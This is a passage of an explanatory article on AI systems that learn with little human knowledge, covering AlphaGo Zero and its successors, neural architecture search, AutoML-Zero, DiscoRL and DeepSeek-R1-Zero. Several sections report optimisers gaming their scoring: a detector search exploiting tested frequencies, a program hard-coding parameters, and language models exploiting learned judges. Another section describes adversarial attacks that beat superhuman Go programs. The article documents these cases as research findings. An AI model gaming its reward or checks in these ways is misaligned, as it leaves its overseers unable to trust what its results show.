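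The search also exploited gaps in the scoring. The simulator calculated sensitivity at 100 frequencies in each band. When it used fewer, the program produced designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly the frequencies tested, much as a lookup table can pass a sorting test that uses only three fixed lists.

Thermal noise, which comes from the random motion of atoms in the mirror coatings, was a larger problem, and the main comparison left it out. When Krenn and colleagues calculated it for their simplified designs, they found unacceptably high levels in those with very short light paths between mirrors. A longer path allows a wider beam, which reduces the noise, so they raised the minimum path from 10 cm to 5 m and ran the optimisation again. Even so, the general-purpose design would need better mirror coatings to deliver its full advantage at low frequencies.

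All of these gains come from simulation. Krenn and colleagues say that researchers still need to study in detail how to control the designs and how well they tolerate noise and lost light. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) trains a neural network to approximate the slow simulator. This speeds up the search, but a design may then score well because of an error in the network, so researchers would need to check the best-scoring designs in the original simulator.

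## Go and chess programs trained without human games

A computer can simulate a game of Go or chess exactly because the rules determine everything that can happen, including who wins. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used this in four successive programs (AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero). Each of the last three dropped some human knowledge that its predecessor had used.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal positions at about 10^170, too many for any program to check, with roughly 250 possible moves per turn.

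### What DeepMind removed

DeepMind first trained one of AlphaGo's neural networks to predict experts' next moves, using 30 million positions from human games. It then improved that network through self-play, in which a program plays against itself. A separate network learned to predict which player would win. Some of the inputs were hand-made features, facts about a position that programmers chose to calculate. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

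AlphaGo Zero used neither human games nor hand-designed features. According to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), its network started with random weights and received only the current and recent positions of the stones.

AlphaZero applied almost the same method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero's designers had used this to turn each training position into eight. Chess has no such symmetry, because pawns move only forwards. The designers' list of built-in knowledge in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) no longer includes symmetry.

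AlphaZero still used the rules to work out where a sequence of moves would lead. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), MuZero learns its own model of the game during self-play and plans with that model. It needs the real game only when it makes a move.

| Program | What its designers removed | What it still received |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games and hand-made input features | The rules, the board's grid and its symmetries |
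| AlphaZero | The board's symmetries | The rules and the grid |
| MuZero | The rules used for planning | The outcomes of real moves and games |

Removing human knowledge made learning slower. KataGo, a Go program that also starts from random play, uses some Go-specific features. AlphaZero succeeded without them, but *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that they significantly speed up KataGo's learning.

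### How self-play works

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value that is near 1 if the player to move is likely to win and near −1 if that player is likely to lose. Both outputs are meaningless at the start of training.

Before each move, the search tries out 1,600 sequences of moves from the current position, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each step in a sequence, it picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier sequences reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that have a high P. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it, so the search tries other moves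 too, and it returns most often to those that lead to good positions.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%, but sequences through B keep reaching better positions. The search might then try B in 1,200 of its 1,600 sequences, raising B's probability to 1,200/1,600 = 75%. The program stores the position with the corrected probabilities, π.

When the game ends, the rules supply a result, z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts the network's settings, θ, to reduce this quantity:

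loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the network predicted the winner. The second is small when its move probabilities match those of the search, and the third discourages extreme parameter values. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

In AlphaGo Zero, each new version also had to pass a test. It played 400 games against the best version so far, and replaced it as the source of training games only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero skipped this test and always used the latest network, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Neither program's training loop contains information about how people play.

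### Match results

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. This network won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten the strongest human professionals 60–0 online.

The score of 100–0 overstates the benefit of removing human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a newer network architecture. In a separate test, two changes to that architecture each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it had the same network architecture, learning algorithm and tree search as AlphaGo Zero, but began with human games and used hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and AlphaGo Master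 4,858, a difference of 327 points.

Silver and colleagues also trained a copy of the network on human games alone. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting professional moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Training on human games helped early on but seems to have limited how strong the network became, which is the pattern Sutton described for built-in knowledge in general.

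### The knowledge that remained

Silver and colleagues listed the Go knowledge that AlphaGo Zero still used:

- **The rules.** The program knew which moves were legal, what position each move would produce, and when a game was over.
- **A scoring method.** Training used Tromp-Taylor scoring, because the Chinese, Japanese and Korean methods are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory.
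- **The grid.** The network received each position as a 19 × 19 image, and its architecture matched that layout.
- **The symmetries.** Training used rotations and reflections of each position. It also used the fact that swapping the colours changes nothing except komi, the points that White receives for moving second.

AlphaGo Zero's designers took its network architecture from image recognition and tuned its search settings for the best results in self-play. They did not exclude any legal moves. Every earlier program had ruled out filling in the player's own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, but AlphaGo Zero had to learn that this was usually a bad move.

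The psychologist Gary Marcus thought the list understated what people had built in. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he called the claim that these programs start "tabula rasa", as blank slates, overstated. In his view, the tree search and the structure of the board are both innate knowledge, because people supplied them. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) summarises his view that AlphaGo Zero is a hybrid of learning and prior human knowledge. It also includes his point that the program cannot play a variant of Go without more training.

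AlphaGo Zero's ratings support Marcus's argument that search is important. When the trained network played its most probable move without searching, its rating was 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the full program. This was also slightly below the rating of the original 2015 AlphaGo, which did search.

Marcus is right that these programs did not start as blank slates, but tree search builds in no preferences about how to play Go. It makes a program look ahead without favouring corners over the centre or attack over defence, and AlphaZero used it for chess and shogi too. It therefore leaves far more room for unfamiliar play than 30 million expert positions do. Recent work also suggests that a program can learn Go without tree search. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a program trained with no human data and no search during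 training. After five months on seven graphics processors, it played at a level comparable to AlphaGo's, though AlphaGo was much weaker than AlphaGo Zero.

### Familiar, abandoned and new play

Much of what AlphaGo Zero learned was already known to human players. Silver and colleagues identified five human joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner, that appeared during self-play. The program also learned to handle openings, endgames and life-and-death problems. It mastered ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, late in training, although they are among the first things a human beginner learns.

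McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found a similar overlap in chess. Using a simple formula, they could recover many of the human concepts they tested, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, from activity inside AlphaZero's network. Accuracy rose sharply after about 32,000 training steps. The network's relative piece values also converged on those in chess manuals. Recovering a concept this way shows that the information is present in the network, but it doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves.

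AlphaZero learned that a queen is worth more than a pawn without training on human games, probably because the rules make a queen more useful and any player who tries to win will come to value it. A solution that resembles a human one is therefore weak evidence of a human prior, because people and programs may both have found what works.

Other human patterns appeared during training and later declined. After 47 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero's most frequent corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion, which is common in professional play. It later switched to a new variation. McGrath and colleagues found that as AlphaZero became stronger, its network first matched one chess engine's measure of threats more closely, then less closely.

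A program may drop a human move for reasons unrelated to the move's quality. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and examined its reply in the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. Two runs gave the Berlin defence a probability of around 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly favoured a different reply. Experts consider the two replies equally good, but someone who saw only one run might have concluded that AlphaZero had refuted the reply it didn't favour.

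The main evidence for new play in Go is a set of joseki variations that, according to Silver and colleagues, were previously unknown. Establishing that a move is new requires comparing it with human games, because the rules determine only whether it wins.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) made this comparison more systematic. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and represented it as a vector, a list of numbers that describes a pattern of activity in AlphaZero's network. To find a concept, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search chose from a position with weaker sequences that it rejected. They looked for the simplest vector that scored the chosen sequence at least as high as the rejected ones at every step.

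This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that fitted only one position. To favour advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed. They also kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier, weaker version. That version studied example positions, and they tested whether it then chose better moves in new positions that used the same concept. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

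They defined novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. They fed positions from both sets into AlphaZero's network and extracted the main patterns of activity from each. They then tried to rebuild each concept from a fixed number of patterns:

novelty = error using patterns from human games − error using patterns from AlphaZero's games

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games account for the concept better than human games do. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive however many patterns they used, which removed another 27.1%. The measure doesn't depend on people judging whether an idea feels new. But it is based on a sample of games, so a concept could pass even if some grandmasters understood it but rarely had occasion to use it.

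Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each worked on three or four, and no two players shared a concept. They first tried a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
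| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. The usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for these counts, so the gain is less certain than reported.

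The experiment also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles, so it cannot rule out that the players simply learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it would affect players who routinely search for unusual ideas. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated to e3. Several moves later, that weakness made it worthwhile to give up the queen. Chess players already knew how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but using them together in this position for a long-term advantage was unfamiliar. The experiment supports the claim that AlphaZero found combinations outside normal expert practice, which is a weaker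 claim than that it found a kind of chess people cannot understand.

### Why winning is a good test

Most specifications leave something out. For example, an empty list passed GenProg's sorting tests. The win condition in a board game is unusually complete, since a player who has won has nothing further to achieve. It is also exact, because the rules determine the result of every finished game without anyone having to judge whether a victory was good enough.

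AlphaGo Zero received the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by fifty, and no extra reward for playing like a professional. Because the reward depended only on who won, this test couldn't wrongly reject a strange move that led to a win. A test of agreement with expert moves would have favoured the network trained on human games, even though it was the weaker player.

People still had to make some design choices to get a test this clear. Silver and colleagues replaced human scoring methods with Tromp-Taylor scoring and stopped Go games after 722 moves. AlphaZero's designers counted overlong chess and shogi games as draws. These choices fill gaps in the human rules but don't specify how to play.

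The test is complete only for a single game, though. Each win is against one opponent, but people who call a program superhuman expect it to beat any human. In self-play, the program plays only versions of itself.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) shows how large that gap can be. The researchers trained a second program to beat KataGo. Its most successful strategy was to make KataGo form a ring of connected stones and then capture the ring. The attack worked even when KataGo's search visited positions up to 10 million times per move, thousands of times as many visits as AlphaGo Zero used in training. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, used the technique to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

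The adversary won under the rules, so the win condition did not cause the failure. Self-play probably produced too few of these rings for KataGo to learn to defend them. Thompson's circuit had a similar weakness at temperatures outside the range it had evolved in.

KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the researchers then retrained their adversary and won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. After the developer added positions from the new attack as well, another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even with 65,536 visits per move. These rates are lower than those against the original KataGo, so the extra training made the attack harder but did not remove the weakness. Human players could easily handle the positions inside the rings.

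### From games to experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, extend the lesson of these programs beyond games, predicting that new AI agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from their own experience, not from human data. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), their premise is that progress from human data alone is slowing. Silver and colleagues had earlier suggested in the AlphaGo Zero paper that expert data may limit what a system can achieve.

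The main difficulty is that most tasks outside games have neither an exact simulator nor a win condition. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) identified the AlphaGo programs' dependence on a perfect model or precise rules as a limitation. Silver and colleagues described their approach as most directly applicable to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole board. A program can play 29 million games of Go against itself, far more trials than a hospital could run with treatments. In Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* (2017), Silver acknowledged that more general real-world use would require learning from less data and experience.

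MuZero offers a partial answer because it learns a model of the game instead of planning with the given rules, but someone must still define winning. Suppose an agent's task is to improve a person's fitness, and its reward depends on resting heart rate and daily steps. The agent may need no examples from human trainers and could find a routine that no trainer would suggest, but choosing those two measurements already relies on a human theory of fitness. A routine that injured the person's knees could score well for months, and one that built strength without adding steps might score badly.

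## Automated search for network architectures and learning rules

People chose AlphaGo Zero's network architecture and loss function. Other researchers have tried to automate both choices. In their experiments, a program searched through options that people had defined.

### How neural architecture search works

Neural architecture search (NAS) designs neural networks automatically. Elsken and colleagues divide it into a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance. The strategy selects a network from the space, and that network's estimated performance guides the next selection.

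Li and Talwalkar (2019) explain in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* that entire networks would have too many parts to search over. Most methods therefore search for a small building block called a cell, and people usually decide in advance how to stack copies of it into a full network.

One widely used search space comes from the DARTS method. For image recognition, its cell has four nodes. Each node takes two inputs, either from earlier nodes or from outside the cell, and applies an operation to each. The search picks these operations from a short list, mostly types of convolution and pooling. Pooling replaces each small patch of an image with its average or maximum. People had already found that these operations worked well on images.

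The DARTS cell for language has eight nodes. The first node has one possible input, the second has two, and so on up to eight. Each node also applies one of four functions, so the space contains 8! × 4⁸ ≈ 2.6 billion cells. A search can't try them all, but every cell has eight nodes and draws its functions from the same four.

Early methods fully trained each candidate network to score it, which took thousands of GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Later methods used weight sharing, in which all candidates use one set of parameters. This cut the computation to a few GPU-days but made the scores less reliable.

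### Random networks as a baseline

Three studies from 2019 compared elaborate search strategies with random selection from the same search space. Li and Talwalkar drew thousands of networks at random, scored them with shared weights, and fully trained the most promising ones. They used about as much computing as DARTS, which keeps a weighted mix of all the allowed operations at each connection and adjusts the mix during the search.

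On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, random search produced a network with an average error of 2.85%, against 2.78% when Li and Talwalkar ran DARTS themselves. On a language task, it reached a perplexity of 55.5, against 55.9 for DARTS. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better. However, a second run of random search on the language task reached only 56.5, and the average error on CIFAR-10 over six runs was 2.92%. Results could vary more between runs of the same method than between the two methods. Earlier papers had made random search look weaker by testing very few random networks, in one case only one.

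Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used a weaker baseline. In each trial, they drew one network at random and trained it, with no search. The table gives the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over repeated trials with different random seeds.

| How the network was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| NAO | 96.86% |
| ENAS | 96.76% |
| DARTS | 96.62% |
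| One random draw | 96.48% |
| BayesNAS | 95.99% |

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested eight methods on five image collections. They measured each method's improvement over the average random network from its own search space:

relative improvement = 100 × (accuracy of searched networks − accuracy of random networks) / accuracy of random networks

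If random networks average 96.0% accuracy and searched networks 96.5%, the relative improvement is about 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, the eight methods' relative improvements ranged from −0.48% to 0.74%. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and image dataset, the searched networks did worse on average than the random ones.

### Why random networks did so well

The random and searched networks shared a search space and a training procedure, which must explain most of their accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested this by training 214 random networks from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10, and accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. The space's designers had already excluded almost every network that would perform badly.

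The training recipe also mattered more than the search. Yang and colleagues trained eight random networks with a simple recipe, then with one that included longer training, larger networks and automatic alterations to the training images. The second recipe raised accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, whereas the largest gain from any search method on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the best recipe, one of the eight random networks reached 98.15% accuracy, 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

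When Yang and colleagues replaced the list of operations with a deliberately worse one, the accuracy of random networks changed by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the cell's hand-designed structure was probably responsible for the good performance.

Search could still be useful, since inaccurate scoring of candidate networks explains part of these results. Yang and colleagues chose methods that needed less than four GPU-days, and most relied on weight sharing. Yu and colleagues tested weight sharing on a catalogue of 423,624 networks with known accuracies, the best of which reached 95.06%, and found that rankings based on shared weights had little connection with the true rankings. When they gave two of the methods true accuracies instead, the chance of beating a random search with the same budget rose from 62% to 92% for NAO and from 7% to 90% for ENAS.

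*A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) similarly notes that random search had succeeded in search spaces already known to contain good networks. Researchers have since found ways to make fair comparisons with less computation. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) collects benchmarks that let them simulate a search on an ordinary processor. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes a newer method in which a language model proposes a starting network and conventional search then varies parts of it.

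### Machine-learning programs built from basic mathematics

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) argued in *AutoML-Zero* that human-designed components bias a search towards human-designed algorithms, so they searched for entire learning algorithms, written as short programs. Each instruction applied one of 65 mathematical operations to numbers in a small memory. To avoid favouring known methods, they chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, and excluded derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

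Every program had three functions:

- **Setup** runs once and can put starting values in the memory.
- **Predict** receives an example, such as an image, and writes a prediction to a fixed place in the memory.
- **Learn** also receives the correct answer and can change the memory so that later predictions improve.

During training, the program runs Predict and then Learn on each example. It then makes predictions on new examples without running Learn. Its score is its median accuracy across several tasks.

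The search began with a population of empty programs. At each step, it removed the oldest program, picked ten at random, and added a slightly changed copy of the best of the ten to the population. The change could add or delete an instruction, alter an instruction's inputs or output, or replace a whole function with random instructions. Over many steps, this process kept helpful changes and gradually discarded the rest.

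### Rediscovered techniques

To test whether the search could work, Real and colleagues generated data with small neural networks and searched for programs that reproduced the networks' outputs. With only one network to match, the search produced a program that contained that network's parameters. Like the lookup table in the sorting example, this program scored well without learning anything. With 100 networks to match, hard-coding the parameters was no longer possible, and the search produced a two-layer neural network that learned by backpropagation, the standard method of working out how each parameter contributed to an error.

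That result depended partly on human choices. For this experiment, Real and colleagues allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs and used data generated by such networks. They acknowledged that both choices favoured known algorithms, so their main experiment used a longer list of operations and real images.

The best program from the main experiment combined several techniques that researchers already used. It added noise to its inputs, multiplied input features together, and rescaled its corrections to a standard size. It made its final predictions with the sum of its parameters from every step of training. People usually average the parameters, but in classification the sum gives the same answers.

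The program used this sum in a more unusual way. At the end of Predict, it replaced the current parameters with the running total, and at the start of Learn, it put the current ones back. The swap had no effect during training, when the two functions alternated. In the final test, Learn never ran, so the total stayed in place. The search had found a familiar technique, but the program's implementation depended on the order in which Real and colleagues ran its functions.

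Real and colleagues also started some searches from the working neural network and changed the task. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 searches added noise inside the network, a known way to prevent a learner from memorising its data. None of 30 searches did so with 800 examples. When training had to be fast, all 30 searches made the corrections smaller over time, another standard technique. With ten image classes instead of two, 24 of 30 searches set the size of the corrections from the average of the network's parameters. They could not explain why this helped, so it is the best candidate for a technique that people did not already understand.

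As with AlphaZero and the value of a queen, the search may have arrived at backpropagation because it works well, not because of a human prior. Real and colleagues may also have missed some unusual results when they interpreted the programs. The raw code was hard to read, so in the experiments with altered tasks they concentrated on patterns that appeared in several independent searches, which would have made them less likely to notice a useful idea that appeared only once.

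### The scale of the tasks

In the main experiment, programs had to tell two classes of small photographs apart, such as cats and trucks. To save time, the search shrank each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. On the full-size images, the best program reached 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.65% for a simpler linear method. The random networks that Yang and colleagues tested averaged 97.03% on the harder task of choosing among all ten classes.

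Much of this gap comes from the search space. Real and colleagues note that the space could not express convolution and that, without loops, the search had to discover each layer of a network separately. Programs also processed one example at a time, so the search could not find techniques that use a batch. The researchers had removed ready-made layers from the space but kept a human plan for what a learning program should look like. They also had to rewrite some lines by hand before the evolved programs worked well on new tasks.

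### A learning rule discovered by machine

AutoML-Zero evolved programs that learn from labelled examples. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a search for a reinforcement-learning rule, which tells an agent how to change its behaviour after receiving rewards (*disco rl*, the project page for a paper in Nature). They call the rule they found DiscoRL.

People normally write these rules as equations, like AlphaGo Zero's loss function. Many use a value function, a prediction of how much reward an agent will receive in future. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, treated it as an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to such basic concepts.

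DiscoRL replaces the equation with a second neural network, the meta-network. The meta-network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions (Gaspard, 2026, *GREMLIN*). The agent then adjusts its network to bring its outputs closer to those targets. The meta-network also has an internal state that it updates as the agent learns (Luo and Li, 2026, *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*).

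Some of the agent's predictions were lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. The meta-network's targets determined what they came to represent, whereas a designer would normally decide that an output stands for, say, expected reward.

At first, the meta-network was random and the agents learned nothing useful from its targets. Oh and colleagues trained a large population of agents in different environments with the same meta-network. They measured how well the agents performed after their updates and calculated how a small change to the meta-network would have affected that performance. This calculation, called a meta-gradient, runs backwards through the agents' learning. They changed the meta-network to improve performance and repeated the process.

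The discovery process required a lot of computation. Gaspard reports that one version used 2,048 specialised processor cores for 60 hours, and that an earlier version reached its best result after about 600 million steps in each of 57 Atari games, or roughly 34 billion steps in total.

### How well the discovered rule performed

Oh and colleagues discovered the earlier version, Disco57, on the Atari games, then used it to train new agents in two collections of environments not used in its discovery, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They added these collections to the discovery process for the later version, Disco103. They tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither had encountered. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that more varied environments produced a stronger rule.

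The rule also worked in unfamiliar environments, where the agents saw different images and had different actions available. These results are more informative than the Atari scores, because the meta-network had trained on the Atari games and could have learned a rule suited only to them.

Some of the learned predictions had no standard human-designed counterpart. They carried information about whether a large reward was coming and how undecided the agent would be among its future actions. A standard value function combines all future rewards into one estimate, so it doesn't separate out either one. This is good evidence that the search found useful quantities that people had not built into their rules.

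People still fixed much of the process. The agent had to learn by moving its outputs towards targets, and designers chose what information the meta-network received. The predictions without an assigned meaning supplemented standard ones. According to Luo and Li, the rule still produces value predictions. People also designed all the training games, and the games' rewards determined which rules counted as good.

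### Tests of the rule in 2026

Gaspard tried to train a meta-network without human-designed games. He built environments from random neural networks and trained a new meta-network, GREMLIN, on 16 of them. He then used GREMLIN to train agents in six human-designed games and compared it with Disco103 and with DQN, a standard hand-written rule. The table shows average scores over five agents, where higher is better.

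| Game | Untrained meta-network | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat the untrained meta-network on all six games, so some of what it learned in random environments carried over to games people had designed. It lost to DQN on all six. An independent researcher produced these results from a single discovery run, which used far less training experience than DiscoRL's.

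Human choices also shaped the random environments. Gaspard chose the form of the rewards and kept only environments in which a variant of DQN learned to beat simple patterns of action. He therefore used a hand-written learning rule to select the environments for discovering a new one. He acknowledges that this may have favoured DQN on the generated games.

Disco103 lost to DQN on four of the six games, which suggests its advantage depends on the conditions. Gaspard used small agents that received short lists of numbers instead of images, and gave them 4 million steps, compared with the 200 million environment steps in DiscoRL's published Atari tests. The comparison may also favour DQN because its agents always chose the action they rated highest, while the others sampled actions according to their probabilities.

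Luo and Li tested Disco103 in another unfamiliar setting, with partners that were learning at the same time. In a cooperative cooking game, its agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, against 2.99 for those trained with MAPPO, a hand-written method. In a short navigation task, however, the Disco103 agent became slightly worse with its original, untrained partner even as the team improved. Luo and Li call their findings "laws", a strong term for results from a handful of simulated tasks. But the results do show that a rule discovered with agents learning alone can behave differently when other agents are learning too.

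### The cost of a wider search space

A wider search space allows more new solutions but also contains many more bad ones. All 214 random networks from the DARTS space reached at least 96% accuracy. In AutoML-Zero's space, only about one random program in 10 million beat a standard learner at fitting a straight-line relationship, even after Real and colleagues had restricted the space to the necessary operations and to programs of the right length. For some other simple tasks, good programs were as rare as one in a trillion.

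Real and colleagues ran their main experiment on 10,000 processes for five days. If each process tested 2,000 programs a second, the low end of their reported speed, the search tested nearly 9 trillion programs, including duplicates. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020) describes the same problem in network design, where simple search methods work well in small, orderly spaces but often require too much computation in larger, more flexible ones.

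A wider search space doesn't guarantee a new result. AutoML-Zero could express algorithms that aren't neural networks at all, yet its best programs mostly used known techniques. Researchers can push a search away from familiar solutions by excluding them. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that bans standard reinforcement-learning mechanisms. After tuning, the resulting algorithms performed competitively on several benchmarks. The ban narrows the space, and people still choose the boundary, but it rules out the easiest way to arrive at a known method. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach by having a language model modify the code of working reinforcement-learning programs.

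DiscoRL's space was more flexible than a list of standard equations, but it had enough fixed structure for Oh and colleagues to calculate which changes would improve the rule. AutoML-Zero had to make random changes to its programs and test them, but its results were easier to inspect. Real and colleagues could remove individual lines from an evolved program to see what each one did, whereas DiscoRL's rule is encoded in the parameters of a neural network.

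## A language model trained to reason from final answers only

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained without human games, a language model learns its language from human writing. Developers usually also teach it to reason by training it on step-by-step solutions that people wrote or approved, but they can leave this stage out. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek did so for its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

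*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* argues that copying human solutions limits a model to the quality of the examples and keeps it from exploring better ways of reasoning that don't resemble people's. Its supplement adds that written solutions often leave out the points where the writer checked or reconsidered the work.

### How the training works

Training began with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model that had learned only to predict text. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. A fixed prompt told it to write its reasoning first and then its answer, each between its own pair of tags. DeepSeek then repeated four steps:

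1. The model writes 16 responses to the same question. They differ because chance plays a part in the choice of each token.
2. A program checks the final answer. In mathematics, a response earns 1 if its answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. For code, the program runs test cases.
3. The program adds a format reward if the reasoning is between the right tags. The two rewards have equal weight.
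4. An algorithm compares the 16 totals and adjusts the model so that the better responses become more likely.

The algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It gives each response an advantage, A, calculated from its reward, r:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 20 are multiples of 3 or 5, and that a correct format earns a reward of 1. The correct answer is 9. The table uses four responses instead of 16. Their mean reward is 1.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.433.

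| Response | Final answer | Accuracy reward | Format reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 |

The format reward makes no difference here because all four responses earned it. If three responses had been correct, each would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so a correct response gets a larger advantage when correct responses are rare. If all four had been wrong, none would have scored above average, and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

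The update then changes the model to increase the average of this quantity over the group:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

Here ρ is the response's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. If response 1 becomes 20% more likely, ρA rises from 1.73 to 2.08. The clip removes any benefit from raising ρ above 1 + ε in one update. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty on D. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed change without tying the model to its starting point.

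The advantage applies to the whole response, so if response 1 reached 9 through two errors that cancelled out, the update makes both errors more likely. Guo and colleagues did not train another neural network to judge the reasoning because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale training.

### Accuracy, length and mixed languages

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 512 responses. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Using the most common of several answers to each question raised accuracy to 86.7%. With either method, the trained model scored well above the average for human competitors.

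The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. They increasingly included checks, fresh starts and alternative approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. The designers didn't directly reward length or checking, so these habits must have spread because they led to more correct answers. The designers did influence length by doubling the maximum to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped.

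People also check their work and start again, so these habits are not new. AlphaZero learned the value of a queen without human games, but R1-Zero's base model had already been trained on a great deal of human reasoning. Copying is a much more likely explanation for R1-Zero's habits than for AlphaZero's piece values.

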